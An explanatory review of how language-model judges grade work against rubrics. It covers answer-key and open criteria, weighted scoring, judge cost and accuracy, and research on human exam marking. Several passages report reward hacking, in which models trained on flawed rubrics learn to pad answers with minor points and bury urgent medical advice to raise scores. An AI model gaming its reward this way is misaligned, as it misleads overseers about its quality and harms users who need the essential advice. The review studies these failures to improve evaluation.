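# Answer-Key Rubrics and Open Criteria for Model Judges

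## Rubrics, their authors and the models that apply them

A model judge is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that grades a piece of work, such as a medical answer, an essay, a research plan or a spreadsheet. The work usually comes from another model. Developers turned to model judges because simple programs cannot check most such work and human graders are slow and expensive. The research organisation RAND reports that its best automatic grader did about as well as a small pilot group of non-expert humans, while taking several orders of magnitude less time and money.

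The first model judges mostly gave a response one overall mark or picked the better of two. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates this phase to the years up to 2023. According to the survey, a single number combined many different qualities and gave little idea of why a response had succeeded or failed. These judges also had known biases. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) lists a preference for longer answers, answers in certain positions, and answers from the judge's own model family.

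A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading a response. The idea came from schools and universities, where examiners have long marked against rubrics. Each criterion is one requirement, such as "the answer names the correct drug", and the judge gives a verdict on it. The person or model that writes the rubric is its author. Much of the literature calls the judge a "verifier" or "grader".

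### From verdicts to a score

Most criteria are binary, meaning the response either meets the requirement or does not. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, also allows ordinal criteria, which have ordered levels like a five-point scale, and nominal criteria, which sort responses into unordered categories. It sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call so that a good impression on one does not influence the verdict on the next. It also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion.

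The verdicts then have to become a number. The usual rule divides the points earned by the points available:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby's fever. A rubric author writes three criteria and weights them 5, 3 and 1, the values that *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) assigns to critical, major and minor requirements. The judge then grades two responses.

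| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today | 5 | met | not met |
| Lists warning signs such as trouble breathing | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take the temperature reliably | 1 | met | met |
| Points earned, out of 9 | | 6 | 4 |
| Score | | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Some rubrics add penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. If the author adds "recommends aspirin" at −3 and response A recommends it, A's score drops to (6 − 3)/9, or 0.33. The penalty doesn't change the denominator, so a perfect response still scores 1. Enough penalties could make the score negative, so Rao and Callison-Burch set a minimum of zero.

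*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) instead requires a response to meet every criterion to pass, so A and B would both fail. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the weighted sum with a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives one overall rating. The looser method gave the best results. The weighted sum is still the common choice, but it makes points interchangeable, which is how Response B earned nearly half marks while omitting the only advice the parent urgently needed.

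### Why one model writes and another grades

Writing a rubric is a small job compared with applying it. For their medical dataset, Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 prompts. In training, the model under development produced 16 responses to every prompt, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini graded them. A single pass through those prompts means grading 320,000 responses, which takes about two to six million verdicts if the judge takes the criteria one at a time. At that volume, a developer's choice of judge depends largely on the price per verdict. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes its default grader, GPT-4.1-mini, as a compromise between agreement with human graders and cost per response.

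A rubric is written only once per task, so it makes sense to spend heavily on writing it, whether on a strong model or on people. Tkachenko and colleagues note that datasets with expert-written rubrics can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. When a model writes the rubrics, it is typically stronger than the model that judges with them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is the default author and the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the default judge.

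Lin makes the boldest case for this division. In Lin's system, a frontier model reads an examination once and extracts the questions with their scoring standards, and cheap models do all the repeated grading. Lin had six inexpensive judge configurations grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. No human marker scored the answers, so the result mainly shows that cheap judges with a rubric agree with one another and with the expensive judges that Lin added as a check.

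Other results are more mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade reports from three AI research assistants against 931 criteria. The judge that cost five to six times less ranked the three systems in the same order as the more expensive one. But it gave higher scores (0.77 versus 0.62 for OpenAI's system), and the two judges agreed on only 78.5% of individual verdicts. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the better rubric author stayed ahead under every judge tried but the absolute scores varied with the judge's strength.

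The clearest evidence of how far cheaper judges can fall short comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three frontier models using the same rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel on about 92% of verdicts. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83% of medical prompts and 76% of science prompts, and most of its errors were giving credit that the panel withheld. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the default judge in the *Co-Evolving* experiments, did worst of the five models compared, and 37% of its medical verdicts gave credit that the panel withheld. A rubric therefore does not make all judges interchangeable, though it may do so for judges above some level of ability on some kinds of criteria. Much of the dispute is about what that level is and which criteria qualify.

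Cost is one reason to separate writing a rubric from applying it. Another is that a model doing both in the same call tends to tailor the criteria to whatever the work contains, as Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They therefore show the rubric's author only the task. Tkachenko and colleagues also show the author sample responses from a strong model, since real responses reveal what a rubric has missed, but they test the finished rubric on different responses.

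Another motive for using rubrics comes from AI safety research on scalable oversight, the problem of getting reliable supervision for a system from people or models less capable than the system itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes the hard case, in which the task may be too difficult for the supervisor "to solve or judge". *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in training, where the weaker judge has to supply the reward. With a rubric, a judge that could not assess a response unaided may still be able to check it against a list.

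In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write better research plans. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model, so its only advantage was the rubric, which other models had extracted from published papers and which the model in training never saw. Human experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals and approved 84% of the extracted rubrics.

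The knowledge in that experiment came from scientists who had already done the research. If nobody has done it, whoever writes the rubric faces the same problem the rubric was supposed to spare the judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes that most oversight schemes break a hard judgment into parts, which helps only if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Rubrics do this too, and the judge may find a criterion such as "the experimental design is sound" no easier than the original question.

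### Evaluation and reward

Developers use rubric scores to measure and compare finished models, and as rewards in training. Training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a prompt, each response is scored, and the model is adjusted to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers first had success with this method in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a final answer or run a test. Rubrics let researchers use the method in medicine, writing and other fields that lack such checks.

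A flaw in a rubric does more damage in training than in evaluation. A model being evaluated has normally not been trained against the rubric, so the flaw distorts its scores only when a response happens to trigger it. Training adjusts the model toward whatever raises its score. If a flaw gives undeserved points, the model will tend to learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. The flaw then changes the model's behavior as well as its scores.

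This can happen in the fever example if the author adds ten minor criteria worth one point each, such as mentioning fluids or light clothing. A response that meets all ten, plus the two criteria that response B met, now earns 14 of 19 points, or 0.74, without advising that the baby see a doctor. Response A, unchanged, falls to 0.32, even though every criterion in the longer rubric is true and harmless.

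*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result from a real training run. A small model trained on weighted medical rubrics raised its score on such criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by physicians and not used in training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. The incentive was present before training. When the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers, naming one extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. The experimenters also grouped the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, so that a group counted only when the response met every criterion in it.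 This recovered about a third of the loss, which suggests that the weighted sum was part of the problem. The damage also depended on the field. In creative and other writing tasks, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways the reward can go wrong, one of which is judge error. They took the criteria that the training judge newly credited between one checkpoint and the next, and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

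The other problem is a gap in the rubric, which a stronger judge did not fix. When frontier models had the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, and very little was on things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between this weighting and the lower ratings as a correlation, but it fits the arithmetic of the fever example well.

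Rubrics written by experts can have such flaws too. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the less essential requirements. A panel of expert personas simulated by a language model decided which requirements were essential, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

### What is left for the judge

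People who write rubrics for cheap judge models try to leave the judge as little as possible to work out. Gunjal and colleagues want a judge to be able to assess each criterion without domain-specific knowledge, and Tkachenko and colleagues advise against any criterion too subjective or complex for a simple judge to grade reliably. Rubrics written by practitioners can require more of the judge. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,464 criteria for investment-banking tasks and identifies nine capabilities that a judge needs to apply them. Some are clerical, like confirming that a spreadsheet has the required tabs. The most common, at 21% of criteria, is recomputing a figure from its inputs. Two of the nine require knowledge that the criterion doesn't state, such as accounting sign conventions or the disclosures an investment memo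 should carry. Even two practising bankers who applied the rubric independently disagreed on about 8% of verdicts.

*RubricBench* (2026) tests judges first with criteria they derived themselves and then with criteria that humans wrote. The second condition isolates the skill of applying a rubric from the skill of writing one. How much skill a judge needs to apply a rubric must depend on the wording. The criterion "Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today" contains the expected answer, but to apply "gives sound advice on urgency", the judge needs to know how dangerous a fever is at two months, which it may not.

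## Criteria that contain the expected answer

In the fever example, "Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today" is an answer-key criterion because it contains part of the expected answer. The judge only has to look for a match in the response.

Some answer-key criteria are result criteria, which name the expected conclusion, value or fact. Others are route criteria, which name a step, method or lemma (a smaller result proved along the way) that the rubric's author expects before the conclusion. Many rubrics mix them. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, adapts the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. Its version adds a weight limit for the raft and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift when the traveller holds it. One of the four criteria is the result that the minimum number of crossings is three. The other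 three are route criteria, which require the response to rule out a single crossing because of the weight, rule out two because the traveller would finish on the wrong bank, and show a plan that works in three. A response that only states "three" earns about a quarter of the marks.

Route criteria help catch lucky guesses. One task in *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark of 223 professional problems, is to schedule the final day of a football league in which four teams are near the relegation places. The result criterion is that all four matches must start at the same time, which a cautious scheduler might propose without any analysis. So the rubric also requires the response to prove that one team, Eibar, will be relegated whatever happens, and to explain why its match still matters. An Eibar win would create a three-way tie, which would bring in a different tiebreak rule and change which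 of two other teams survives. The drawback is that a correct response may take a different route.

### Two tests

The wording of a criterion doesn't always make clear whether it is an answer key. One test is to ask whether the criterion would have to be rewritten if its author had the answer wrong. "Concludes that the minimum is three crossings" would need a new number, so it is an answer-key criterion. "Finds the correct minimum" could stay as it is, because it leaves the judge to work out the minimum. For a route criterion, the test is to suppose a mistake in the author's solution instead. If the step it names doesn't work, the author has to name a different one.

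The other test is whether a judge that cannot answer the question could still apply the criterion. In another problem from Patel and colleagues, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 and wants to know where and when the meeting it mentions took place. The letterhead includes a five-digit ZIP code, but the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963, so the letter is probably a forgery. Four frontier models averaged 0.48 on this problem. A judge that would have missed the anachronism can still apply the criterion "Notes that ZIP codes did not exist in 1955", because it only has to find that remark in the response.

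Published guidelines for rubric authors often lead to criteria that pass both tests. Patel and colleagues tell authors to replace "Calculates the length of side AB" with "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters". With the first wording, a judge that cannot do the geometry can confirm that the response gives a length but not that the length is right. They also want each rubric to be complete enough for a reader to reconstruct the answer from it. Gunjal and colleagues want rubrics that judges can apply without domain knowledge and that capture the essential facts, reasoning steps and conclusions. It is hard to meet both demands without writing the answer into the criteria.

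A criterion can include the expected value and still be incomplete. Tkachenko and colleagues give "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x" as an example of a bad criterion, because it doesn't identify the company or the year. Their improved version specifies T-Mobile's ratio for the year ended December 31, 2024. The judge receives only the response and one criterion at a time, so it cannot get the missing details from the rest of the rubric.

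The two tests can give different results. One of Patel and colleagues' problems concerns a magazine article that describes the sun setting behind a monastery in Bhutan. A response can meet one of the criteria by noting that the monastery lies northeast of the viewpoint, or by giving another argument that the writer could not have seen the sunset from that viewpoint. This criterion passes the first test because it contains the expected conclusion. But if a response gives another argument, the judge has to decide whether it is sound, and a judge with little information about the site may get this wrong.

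Rubric writers can also leave the answer out by mistake. Aich and colleagues list nine ways a rubric can fail, including "ungrounded verification", in which a criterion tells the judge to check something without supplying the expected answer or an acceptable margin of error. They inserted this flaw into 60 expert-written rubrics, rewriting about half of the criteria in each, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name what was wrong. It did not identify the flaw in any of them. Their list also includes rigid criteria, so adding more of the expected answer does not always improve a rubric.

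### An example: the sum of the odd numbers

Suppose the task is to prove that the first n odd numbers sum to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 = 3². One response uses induction. It first proves the case n = 1, where the sum is 1 = 1². It then shows that each case leads to the next, because if the first k odd numbers sum to k², adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². The claim therefore holds for every n.

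Another response uses nested squares. It starts with a single dot and adds an L-shaped border of three dots to make a 2 × 2 square, then a border of five dots to make a 3 × 3 square. Enlarging a k × k square takes k dots along one side, k along another and one in the corner, or 2k + 1. Each border therefore has the next odd number of dots, so the first n odd numbers fill an n × n square.

Both proofs are correct. The table shows how they do on three criteria. The last is an open criterion, which gives a standard and leaves the judge to decide whether the response meets it.

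| Criterion | Kind | Induction | Nested squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Concludes that the sum is n²" | Result | Met | Met |
| "Uses induction from n = 1" | Route | Met | Not met |
| "Every step follows" | Open | Met | Met, if the judge can follow the diagram |

The result criterion doesn't help judge the proof here, because the question already states the result. Any response can meet it by copying that result, whether or not its proof works. If the task were to find a formula for the sum, the same criterion would be a useful answer key.

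The route criterion gives the judge something definite to look for. Even a judge that could not prove the theorem could find a first case and a step from k to k + 1. But on a literal reading, the nested-squares proof fails the criterion. A generous judge might count the growing square as induction in geometric form, since it also starts from n = 1 and moves from each case to the next.

The open criterion applies equally to both proofs, and its wording would suit any theorem. But it gives the judge no help with the second response, where the judge has to see why each border contains 2k + 1 dots and decide whether a diagram of a few small squares establishes the pattern for every n.

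### How authors produce a key

The most direct way to make an answer key is to split up an answer that already exists. Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, did this with written entrance examinations from two Brazilian universities, which publish the answers they expect. Their method has four steps:

1. The Brazilian model Sabiá-4 receives a question and its official answer, and splits the answer into binary criteria.
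2. The model under test answers the question.
3. Sabiá-4, now acting as the judge, receives the question, the response and the criteria, but not the official answer. It gives a verdict on each criterion and cites the relevant passage of the response.
4. The score is the share of criteria met, multiplied by ten.

One question is about the role of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, in muscle contraction. According to the official answer, ATP provides the energy to separate the cross-bridges between the proteins actin and myosin. Sabiá-4 turned this into three criteria: the response says that ATP provides energy for the process, mentions the separation of the cross-bridges, and names actin and myosin. A response that leaves out only the separation meets two criteria and scores 6.67.

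With this method, Santos and colleagues judged 18,480 responses from 21 models for about $83. To check Sabiá-4's judgments, two people applied the same criteria to a small sample and gave 200 verdicts each. They agreed with each other on 94.5% of verdicts, and with Sabiá-4 on 89.5% and 87.0%. The gap looks wider on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, at 0.82 between the two people and 0.69 and 0.64 with the model. Sabiá-4's most common error was to give credit that the people withheld. Because the reviewers also used the generated criteria, the comparison measures how well Sabiá-4 applies them, but not whether they fairly represent the official answer. Sabiá-4 was also one of the 21 models under test, though Santos and colleagues found no sign that it favored any family of models.

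Most of the KWBench tasks come from real business situations, so Maloo had no official answers to split into criteria. Maloo started instead with notes on each task, which describe how an expert would read the situation, the insight that separates a good analysis from a plausible bad one, and the mistakes that models will probably make. At least three language models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, each drafted a rubric from these notes. Maloo then chose the best criteria and rejected any rubric if a response could make the predicted mistakes and still pass the mandatory criteria.

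The instructions for these rubrics call for explanations as well as conclusions, which in practice puts more of the answer into the criteria. For a task about announcing layoffs, an early criterion was whether the response identifies the surviving employees as the audience. The revised version also requires the response to explain why, and states in parentheses that the survivors determine the company's future and are the ones who might leave. Without that parenthetical, the judge would have to decide what counts as a good explanation.

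The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives one response and one criterion and decides whether the response contains the specific reasoning the criterion describes. It does this 15 times per response, in separate calls. The response doesn't have to use the expert's vocabulary, so a discussion of misaligned incentives can count without the term "principal-agent problem". The judge can run code to check calculations for criteria about numbers. A response that fails any of the five mandatory criteria scores zero.

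Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, also took the benchmark and met all the mandatory criteria on only 30 of the 223 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to meet them all on the football task. The benchmark therefore depends on the idea behind the second test, that a judge can grade answers to questions it would get wrong. That is plausible for criteria this specific, but Maloo used a single judge and did not measure its agreement with human graders.

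Maloo describes these rubrics as tests for dangerous wrong answers rather than right ones. About 28% of the 1,131 mandatory criteria require the response to avoid a particular mistake. For example, when a short seller (an investor who profits if a company's share price falls) publishes an attack on the company, the response must not recommend a point-by-point rebuttal. By the first test, this criterion is still an answer key, because Maloo would have to rewrite it if a rebuttal turned out to be the best move. Other criteria name the right answer. In one task, a chief executive must choose between layoffs and a 40% pay cut, and a mandatory criterion requires the response to choose layoffs, so even a well-argued case for the pay cut scores zero. In a checklist, Maloo warns against rubrics that encode one "right answer" and recommends testing the quality of the reasoning instead.

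### Reference answers

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed reference-guided grading, an early method similar to an answer key. They had noticed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, misjudged arithmetic that it could do itself. In one problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct, explaining that 100, 90 and 90 add up to 295. Given the problem without the two answers, it got 280.

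They then had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders, for 20 judgments. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, though it often repeated the mistakes in the answers it was grading. In the last condition, GPT-4 first solved each problem in a separate call. The experimenters put that solution into the judging prompt as a reference answer and told GPT-4 to begin by comparing both responses with it, which cut the failures to 3.

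These figures come from a small sample and are outdated, since current frontier models can add up the price of ten books. But the experiment separates two benefits of an answer key that usually come together. GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, so the improvement came from settling on an answer before seeing the responses, not from anyone else's knowledge. A key from a stronger model or an official examiner has this benefit too, and it can also give the judge knowledge it lacks.

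A judge given a complete reference answer has to decide which parts of it matter and how far a response may depart from it. The author of an answer key makes those decisions in advance, which simplifies the judge's work but can lose part of the answer. Suppose a student writes that ATP provides the energy for actin and myosin to bind, and that the cross-bridges later separate without it. Read literally, this meets all three of Sabiá-4's criteria, yet it contradicts the official answer, in which ATP powers the separation. A judge given the official sentence would be more likely to notice the contradiction.

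When the expected answer is a single value, a rubric that contains it differs little from a reference answer. For 292 of their problems, Patel and colleagues use no rubric and have the judge compare the response with one target answer, treating 0.5 and ½ as the same. Developers can also supply both a rubric and a reference answer. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research plans and gave the judge the question, a reference answer and a rubric.

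### Criteria that repeat the question

Some criteria look like answer keys but only restate the user's instructions. One GIM problem is to explain the infinite monkey theorem to five different audiences, in exactly 100 words each. A judge can check the word counts without knowing the theorem, so this criterion passes the second test. It fails the first because the number 100 came from the user, so an author who had misunderstood the theorem would not need to change it. Such checks can still be worth having. The four frontier models averaged only 0.31 on this problem.

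It is harder to tell whether a criterion contains the expected answer when the instruction implies something the user didn't write. The annotators for *RubricBench* derived their criteria only from the instruction, but they included implicit requirements, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for the elderly. "Follows the user's request for a walking tour" restates the instruction, while "Includes rest breaks" contains a small part of the expected answer. Whoever wrote that criterion relied on knowledge of older walkers, and a judge without that knowledge can apply it.

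Wang and colleagues measured how often criteria repeat the question. They gave a language model each question with its rubric and asked which criteria it could infer from the question alone. The share of inferable criteria was 11.9% for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, and 31% and 34% for two sets of research-planning tasks from Goel and colleagues, whose work is the main predecessor to Wang's. In training, a model can meet such criteria by paraphrasing the question, as with the empty-result criterion in the odd-numbers example.

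To avoid this, Wang and colleagues took each question from a research paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its methods and experimental design. A model then drafted some criteria from the question alone and others from the question and reference answer together, and kept the ten most important. In the resulting dataset, 3.7% of the criteria repeated the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote these criteria and measured the repetition, so the comparison with the older datasets may somewhat favor the new one.

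## Criteria that state a standard and leave the verdict to the judge

"Gives sound advice on urgency", from the fever example, is an open criterion. It fails both tests for an answer key because it states a standard and the judge must decide whether the response meets it.

A judge can apply some open criteria with little more than a good command of the language. Most current models could apply "keeps a friendly tone", for example. Criteria about reasoning, completeness and method require knowledge of the subject, of a different kind for each.

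### What the judge has to know

Suppose the criterion is "The reasoning is sound", and a response tells the parent that the baby's temperature is 38.5 °C, that a fever below 39 °C is harmless at any age, and that the parent can therefore wait. A judge can check from the text alone that the conclusion follows from the premises. Rejecting the argument requires the knowledge that the second premise is false for a baby this young. Without that knowledge, the judge can still catch contradictions, arithmetic errors and conclusions that don't follow, but it will pass a valid argument from a false premise.

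Completeness is harder to judge because the judge has to identify what the response leaves out. Another response might explain how to take the temperature, recommend fluids and list warning signs, but never mention seeing a doctor. The judge will catch this omission only if it checks for that advice, which the criterion "The answer is complete" doesn't mention. Otherwise, it may judge by length or by how thorough the response sounds.

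A developer can tell the judge to list what a complete answer needs before it reads the response. The judge then writes its own answer key, which is only as good as its knowledge of the subject. This is not a problem when the question specifies what counts as complete. For example, if an exam question asks students to name three cell structures, an answer that names only two is clearly incomplete.

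To assess whether a method is sound, the judge needs to know which methods work and when they fail. A response might compare patients who chose a new drug with patients who declined it, find that the first group recovered faster, and credit the drug. Healthier patients may have been more likely to choose the drug, so the comparison cannot show its effect, even if the figures are correct and the drug works. Knowing the right conclusion wouldn't help the judge assess the method, because a bad method can also lead to the right conclusion. The judge also has to recognise good methods that it would not have chosen, or it will mark down work like the nested-squares proof for being unfamiliar.

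### How reliably judges apply open criteria

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, measured judges' accuracy on different types of criteria. Their benchmark has 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a model's response and one criterion for whether the response followed the instruction. People had written or checked all the criteria, but models supplied the reference verdicts:

1. Four models graded each response against its whole list of criteria. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
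2. The four models reconsidered the remaining criteria one at a time. Where they now agreed, the case went into an easy set.
3. Two reasoning models settled the other cases. Where those two agreed, the case went into a hard set, and Pan and colleagues discarded the rest.

Two people who labelled 160 of the cases matched the reference verdicts on 85% of them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four judges on some of the 13 types of criteria.

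| Type | Example | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limit | Cites at least three clues in each explanation | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Content inclusion | Gives a recommended length of stay for each destination | 77.1 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| Quality requirement | Each sentence has a clear meaning | 74.8 | 83.2 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Persona | Sounds like a painfully shy 11-year-old | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
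| All 13 types | | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

Quality requirements and personas are open criteria, whereas a judge can check a quantity limit by counting. Three of the four judges were less accurate on quality requirements than on quantity limits, by 13 points for o3-mini and 3 to 4 points for the other two. The fourth, GPT-4o, was 4 points more accurate on quality requirements.

The difference is probably larger in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues discarded the criteria on which four models agreed at once, which removed the easiest cases, and counting clues is more likely to be easy than judging clarity. But the reference verdicts may also exaggerate the difference. If they are less reliable for open criteria, some of the judges' apparent errors on those criteria are errors in the labels.

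A judge's average accuracy can hide poor performance on hard cases. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, fell from 84% on the easy set to 56% on the hard one, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard set, at 85%, but it was one of the two models used to settle the labels. On a sample from both sets, GPT-4.1 scored 82% when it graded the criteria one at a time and 70% when it graded the whole list at once.

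Few of these criteria need specialist knowledge. A judge can know all the relevant facts and still misjudge a shy 11-year-old's voice. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) comes closer to testing knowledge. In its framework, GER-Eval, a model writes criteria for a task, and the same model or another one applies them. The criteria are open, such as coherence, engagement and accuracy, and each has a description and a scale. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, scored texts from four datasets using both these criteria and the ones human raters had used.

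With the human criteria, the models ranked conversational replies much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlations were between −0.09 and 0.30 for summaries of biomedical papers, and fell between these two ranges for news summaries and general chat responses.

The judges also agreed with one another much less on the biomedical summaries. When they applied criteria that Llama had written, their agreement was 0.07 for accuracy and 0.19 for completeness, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for the coherence of conversational replies.

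Siro and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable judges where the criteria depend on facts and specialist knowledge. Missing knowledge is a plausible cause, but it doesn't explain everything in their data. On the same summaries, agreement was just as low for clarity (−0.02) and coherence (0.05), which should require less biology. The human scores covered readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness, with no separate category for factual accuracy. The summaries may also have been too similar in quality for anyone to rank consistently.

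The experiment shows that a judge can be consistent without being right. GPT-4o scored the biomedical summaries twice using the human criteria, once with sample scores in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.73 with each other, but neither correlated above 0.30 with the human scores.

### Mark schemes in school examinations

Examination boards in England used both forms well before model judges existed. A points-based mark scheme, like an answer key, lists what earns credit, usually at one mark per point. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of work, each worth a band of marks. The examiner picks the description that fits best, then chooses a mark within that band (Macinska and Benton, 2020, *The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes*).

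Macinska and Benton cite research that finds levels-based marking typically less accurate, because an examiner can't grade an essay by matching it against a list. But exam boards use levels-based schemes mainly for essays, which would be hard to mark under any scheme. Bramley (2009), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, compared questions worth similar numbers of marks. The data included more than 114,000 pairs of marks from 38 public examinations, in which team leaders had re-marked samples of their examiners' work.

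On one-mark questions, the two marks were identical 99.4% of the time when the scheme gave a single accepted answer and 96.7% of the time when it was points-based. On questions worth five to nine marks, points-based and levels-based schemes produced equal agreement. On questions worth ten or more, levels-based schemes produced more agreement. Bramley is cautious about this last result because the high-mark essays came largely from particular subjects. Team leaders may also let a small difference on an essay stand when they would correct the same difference on a short answer.

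The finer judgements examiners make on essays carry information. Macinska and Benton found that exact marks predicted students' results elsewhere slightly better than bands alone, with a median gain in correlation of 0.03.

Suto and Nádas (2008), in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, also tested whether people without examining experience can apply these schemes. They gave the same biology answers to experienced examiners, biology teachers, biology graduates, other graduates and people without a degree. On 13 questions that markers could mark just by matching or scanning for a short item, all five groups agreed almost perfectly with the principal examiner. On ten questions that needed more interpretation, every group did worse, and the people without degrees did worst. Markers' general level of education predicted their accuracy better than their education in biology. Suto and Nádas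 suggest that the main skill is reading a mark scheme as its author intended.

Training can narrow the gap between inexperienced and expert markers on questions that need interpretation. In *Thinking about making the right mark*, Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009) report that inexperienced physics graduates agreed with the principal examiner on 67% of such questions before one training meeting and 77% after it. Expert examiners' agreement rose from 76% to 79%. The study had no untrained control group, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

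The physics schemes were all points-based and listed what earned credit even for questions that needed interpretation, so English is a better test of open standards. For *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) had 57 people with English degrees, some of whom had taught, mark the same 98 test papers by 14-year-olds. Teaching experience made no significant difference to reliability on the general reading questions or the longest writing task, but it did on two Shakespeare tasks. On the reading task, the graduates' marks had an average correlation of 0.78 with the chief marker's, compared with 0.86 for experienced markers.

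The longest writing task did not separate the groups as the Shakespeare tasks did, so open standards were probably not the main difficulty. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that the Shakespeare tasks required familiarity with what pupils at that stage had studied. They propose giving questions with exhaustive marking criteria to machines or non-specialists, and questions with vague criteria to subject specialists, or to teachers if the question depends heavily on the curriculum.

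A larger study of English examinations for 16-year-olds, *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, compared 97 examiners, 81 trainee teachers and 181 undergraduates. The groups were equally accurate overall, though the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. Certain groups found some questions harder to mark reliably, and surface features such as the number of marks did not predict which questions.

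These results are encouraging for cheap model judges, with one large reservation. English undergraduates generally know more about English than the school pupils whose work they mark, whereas a cheap model may know less than the frontier model it grades.

*Tools for the trade*, a study of what makes school examination marking reliable, notes that some of human examiners' understanding of how to apply a scheme remains tacit. The history examiners it surveyed found sample scripts and discussion with colleagues useful. Developers can give a model judge sample responses too, but in Siro and colleagues' experiment this helped only some judges with the biomedical summaries. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.14 to 0.30, while Mixtral's fell from 0.30 to 0.28.

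### Sadler's argument against fixed lists

All this research takes the list of criteria as given and examines how well markers apply it. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), D. Royce Sadler, a researcher in higher education, argues that a list fixed in advance can produce the wrong grade even when the marker makes no mistakes. Sadler calls this problem indeterminacy, as distinct from vagueness, which a clearer definition could fix. The argument covers tasks with many good answers, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. It excludes work whose quality depends only on meeting set performance criteria, such as a technical solution that has to be effective, efficient and robust.

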